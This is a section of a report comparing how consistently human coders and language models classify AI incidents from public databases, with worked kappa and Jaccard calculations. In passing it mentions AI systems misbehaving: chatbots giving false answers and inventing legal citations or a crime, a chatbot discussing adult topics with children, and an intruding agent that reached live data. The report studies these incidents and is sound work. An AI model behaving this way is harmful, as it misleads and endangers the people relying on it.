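Judging by the wording of their categories, most of the schemes covered so far could let two assessors defend different classifications of the same event. To measure how often people actually disagree, several research teams have given two people the same reports of AI incidents, many of them from public databases, and compared their answers.

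### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, relies on reports from the public and experts, mostly news articles. Each incident has its own identifier, an idea borrowed partly from CVE. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the database's guide for editors defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and involves an AI system. The OECD's monitor uses language models to find relevant events in the news. It separates incidents, which led to harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm.

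In spring 2026 the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The two collections find and define their cases differently, so the gap is weak evidence of how often AI causes harm.

Under the OECD's definitions, the data-leak flaw EchoLeak would be a hazard, because an attacker could have used it but nobody is known to have done so. An editor at the AI Incident Database would have to decide whether it was a "near harm event". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats the line between an incident and a near miss as unsettled.

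The wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot is easier to classify because a customer lost money. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) shows that this incident appears in both collections and in a third, the AIAAIC Repository. The paper combines the three collections without removing duplicates, so its data contain the incident three times.

### CSET's harm taxonomy and MIT's tracker

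The AI Incident Database offers several taxonomies. MIT's domain taxonomy and the one from CSET, a Georgetown research centre, record what harm an incident caused. MIT's causal taxonomy and GMF (goals, methods and failures) record why the incident happened. This keeps causes and harms in separate columns.

The 2026 revision of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, uses CSET's taxonomy for the harm section of a reporting form for AI security incidents. The form covers physical health; financial loss; damage to objects, intangible property, infrastructure or the natural environment; and violations of human rights, civil liberties and democratic norms.

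MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies a similar list to every incident in the AI Incident Database. Ten of the tracker's 13 categories are based on CSET's work, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*. The tracker's designers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates it in each category on a five-level scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

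"Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so Moffatt's loss of C$812 might get the same financial rating as an incident in which nobody lost anything. The intruding agent incident could be rated above negligible in several categories, such as privacy, because one model reached live data, and property, because systems ran the malicious package. The totals for the 13 categories therefore add up to more than the number of incidents.

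### Kappa and the Jaccard index

Most of the incident studies measure agreement between coders, the people assigning the categories, with Cohen's kappa, the Jaccard index or both, as the studies of company filings do. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so it can be low even when two coders agree on most cases.

For example, two coders each label 90 of the same 100 incidents "harm" and 10 "no harm". They agree on 80 incidents, all of which both labelled "harm". If they had handed out the same labels at random, both would have chosen "harm" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of incidents and "no harm" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone would give agreement on 82. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = −0.11, which means the coders agreed slightly less often than they would have by chance.

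The Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both coders chose by the number at least one chose, suits schemes that allow several labels per case. It does not correct for chance agreement and ignores labels that neither coder used. If "harm" is the only label in the example, both coders applied it to 80 of the 100 incidents and only one coder applied it to each of the other 20. The index is therefore 0.80, although kappa for the same answers is −0.11.

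The same problem occurs in real data. Two annotators working for Popchanovska and colleagues considered 32 possible labels for each of 300 records, which makes 9,600 yes-or-no decisions. Both chose the label in 931 of them, only one did in 486, and neither did in the rest. They therefore agreed on 95% of the decisions, but kappa was 0.76 and the Jaccard index was 0.66.

For a rare label, percent agreement can be much higher than kappa. The annotators agreed on 97% of the records about whether a company had responded with "conflict of interest protections", but kappa was 0.17. One annotator used the label three times and the other eight times, and they applied it to the same record only once.

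Plain kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious. If one coder rates an incident's harm "catastrophic", it makes no difference whether a second coder chooses the level just below or "negligible". Researchers can give partial credit for near misses, but then they have to decide how far apart the levels are. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses the tracker's data, warns that the order of the levels does not justify treating the steps between them as equal.

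### Studies with one label per incident

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied 156 serious failures in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. They sorted the root causes into four categories: infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. Two people first tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and revised it where they disagreed. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each.

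To test agreement, the researchers had 31 of the 156 incidents labelled again. The new labels matched the old ones about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). About 60% of all the incidents were engine failures and 20% were infrastructure failures, so chance agreement should be a little over 40%. In that case, 29 matches out of 31 (94%) would give a kappa of 0.89, but 28 (90%) would give 0.83, so the reported 90% is probably rounded. A single incident can change kappa by 0.06.

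Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, reports perfect agreement for a scheme with six classes: model drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operational failures. An engineer at Meta received the class definitions and descriptions of 20 incidents, without Bajaj's labels, and chose the same class as Bajaj for each one. Bajaj discloses that this engineer also wrote one of the studies the paper discusses.

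Twenty cases are too few to show that coders will nearly always agree. If two coders agreed on only 86% of such incidents in the long run, they would still agree on 20 in a row about one time in 20. The sample also covered only five of the six classes, because Bajaj had no real examples of a purely operational failure.

Some of the 20 could have fit more than one class. When a chatbot invented legal citations, for example, the model's behaviour caused a legal problem, and both coders classified the case by the consequence rather than the cause. An assessor could similarly put the Air Canada case, one of Bajaj's opening examples, under integration because nothing checked the chatbot's answer against the airline's policy, or under safety and compliance because the answer made the airline liable.

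*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder coding task, using 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. Coders chose one harm to the individual child and one wider harm to society, each from 11 broad categories, and one main failure that led to the harm.

In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded the harm as a loss of autonomy, since the student was not physically injured, and the failure as poor reliability. They also noted that no person had confirmed the alert before the armed response, so another coder could have coded the failure as inadequate oversight.

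Two coders independently labelled a random 150 of the incidents before discussing them. Most of the results use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and can handle missing labels. Alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failures. By Krippendorff's convention, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. Agreement was lowest, with a kappa of 0.58, on a yes-or-no flag for incidents that might have caused serious harm but whose reports could not confirm it.

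The coders had particular trouble telling a "violation of contextual norms", such as a chatbot discussing adult topics with 13-year-olds, from a failure to comply with rules. This affects the main findings because the two are the first and third most common failures in the data and together account for 625 incidents, or 47%. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their results on failures as provisional.

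### Studies with several labels

Popchanovska and colleagues classified what companies, courts and others did after an incident, such as withdrawing a product or paying compensation. The language model GPT-5-mini extracted these responses from news articles and gave each record up to five labels. Two annotators labelled 300 records from the same extracted responses, without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

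The two annotators chose the same set of labels for only 81 records, or 27%. They disagreed partly because one used more labels than the other, 1,265 in total compared with 1,083. Even if the second annotator had also chosen every label in the smaller set, the Jaccard index could not have exceeded 0.86.

The annotators saw the names of the categories but not their definitions or the rules for borderline cases. The result therefore measures how consistently people interpret the names, and clear definitions might have improved agreement. On the other hand, the annotators worked from a ready-made list of responses. If they had read the articles themselves, they could also have disagreed about what had happened.

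Bieringer and colleagues tested their security form on a much smaller scale. Two of them first tried it on 16 incidents and changed some of the questions. Three of them then used the revised form on five incidents. The Jaccard index per incident ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. The form allows open answers, so somebody has to decide whether "stolen records" and "data leak" count as the same answer.

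The coders disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of the three had much less background than the third. They also found it hard to judge whether an incident could affect other AI systems, and the researchers knew of no standard method for doing so.

### What separates high from low agreement

| Study | Cases compared | What coders chose | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajaj | 20 | One of six classes | Kappa 1.00 |
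| Ranganathan and colleagues | 31 | One of four technical causes | Kappa 0.89 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 300 | Up to five of 32 responses | Kappa 0.76, Jaccard 0.66 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | One category for each kind of harm, one failure, and a yes-or-no flag | Alpha 0.73 and 0.67, kappa 0.58 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 5 | Open answers on a form | Jaccard 0.71 |

The scores in the table are not directly comparable. The 0.71 for the security form is not corrected for chance, so the gap between it and the 0.73 for harms to children is larger than it looks. The studies also used different incidents, and the same coders using the same scheme will agree more on clear-cut cases than on borderline ones.

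Having fewer categories did not always lead to more agreement. The schemes with four and six classes had the highest agreement, but the flag for possible serious harm, which had only two options, had the lowest kappa of these overall results. That flag required coders to judge what might have happened.

Allowing only one label per incident prevents disagreements about how many to use, but coders then have to decide which of several true descriptions matters most. In Ranganathan and colleagues' study, if an incident had several causes, the engineer chose the one that appeared first in the summary. Jiao and colleagues asked for the failure most directly involved in the harm, a more meaningful criterion but one that requires more judgement.

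Coders may agree when the record contains a fact that settles the classification. This may explain the results better than the idea that technical causes are easier to classify than social harms. The Microsoft result and the trouble with harm on the security form fit that idea, but the study of children found more agreement on harms than on failures, many of which were social or organisational.

The best evidence for this comes from comparing labels within the study of responses, because the annotators, records and instructions were the same for every label. Kappa was 0.91 for action by courts and police, 0.92 for limits on sales and 0.89 for financial remedies, but only 0.55 for "societal impact assessment" and 0.58 for "safety decision frameworks". A reader can usually tell from an article whether somebody sued, but has to judge whether a company's promise to review its product counts as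 a safety framework.

Training probably helps too. The Microsoft engineers had a rulebook and knew the service, while two of the coders who used the security form lacked a background in harm. But none of these studies had trained and untrained coders classify the same incidents, so they cannot show how much difference training makes.

### Language models as coders

When Bieringer and colleagues tried ChatGPT on their security form, its agreement with the human coders was only around 0.55. They recommended using language models only to support people. In the study of responses, GPT-5-mini had a Jaccard index of 0.76 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, higher than the 0.66 between the two annotators.

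Higher agreement with the annotators does not show that the model is more accurate than they are. Suppose one annotator labels an incident "investigation", the other chooses "investigation", "lawsuit" and "compensation", and the model chooses "investigation" and "lawsuit". The annotators' index with each other is 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33, while the model's is 0.50 with the first and 0.67 with the second. The model scores higher with both because its answer falls between theirs, regardless of which of the three answers is right.

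MIT's tracker gets all its ratings from such a model. The MIT AI Risk Repository states that the model's ratings match the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts' ratings match each other, but it gives no figure and describes the article on this as forthcoming. It also says that some mistakes probably remain and advises users to treat trends in the data as indicative.

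Even with a figure, that comparison would make the model look better than it is. Suppose two experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If the consensus is always right, a model could match it as often as the experts agree with each other and still be wrong 32% of the time, compared with 20% for each expert.

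### Coders can agree and be wrong

Two coders who read the same misleading record can easily make the same mistake. In one case that Popchanovska and colleagues examined, ChatGPT had falsely said that a Norwegian man killed two of his sons. The model that labelled the responses recorded that a company had restricted its product, but the restriction mentioned in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool. A second coder who saw only "the company suspended the tool" would probably have chosen the same label.

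This could happen with causes, as in the case of the intruding agent. In July 2026, two coders who relied on Anthropic's first explanation could both have classified the Claude incidents as an operational failure, for a kappa of 1.00, but both might have had to change their answer in September.

The Microsoft rule for incidents with several causes has a similar weakness. An incident summarized as "the network failed and the model timed out" counts as an infrastructure failure, but it counts as an engine failure if the engineer reverses the two halves of the sentence. Coders who follow the rule will agree on the category, but the totals will depend partly on how engineers word their summaries.

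High agreement between coders does not show that a scheme is complete. Coders would agree almost perfectly on whether an incident happened on a weekday or at a weekend, and those two categories would cover every dated incident, but the scheme would leave out what a safety team needs to know.

### Would banks agree on their losses?

The European Banking Authority relied on expert opinion to assess its 26 loss categories, which does not measure how often coders agree. Agreement can't be calculated from ordinary loss reports either, because each bank classifies only its own losses. Researchers could measure disagreement over software flaws because two organisations often score the same flaw.

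A supervisor could fill this gap by sending the same 100 loss descriptions to ten banks and comparing the categories they choose. The descriptions should include awkward cases, such as a chatbot that invents a fee, as well as easy ones, such as robberies and floods. If most of the cases were easy, the banks could agree on nearly all of them without showing that they classify AI losses consistently.

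### Harm that no single incident contains

The MIT AI Risk Repository acknowledges that its severity scale rates individual incidents and so misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers.

The effect is visible in the tracker's data. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* analyses a version with 1,498 incidents, of which only 24 (1.6%) are in the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm. The same domain has 19% of the classified entries in MIT's collection of published risks. Malicious use accounts for 38% of incidents but 16% of published risks. A journalist can report a voice-cloning fraud more easily than a gradual fall in graduate hiring, because the fraud has a specific victim and date.

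A newspaper might report that a company replaced 50 junior staff with AI, and an incident database could include the story. But adding up such stories would not reproduce what Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, because most employers that hire fewer graduates never announce it. More careful coding would not help, since coders can only classify reported events.
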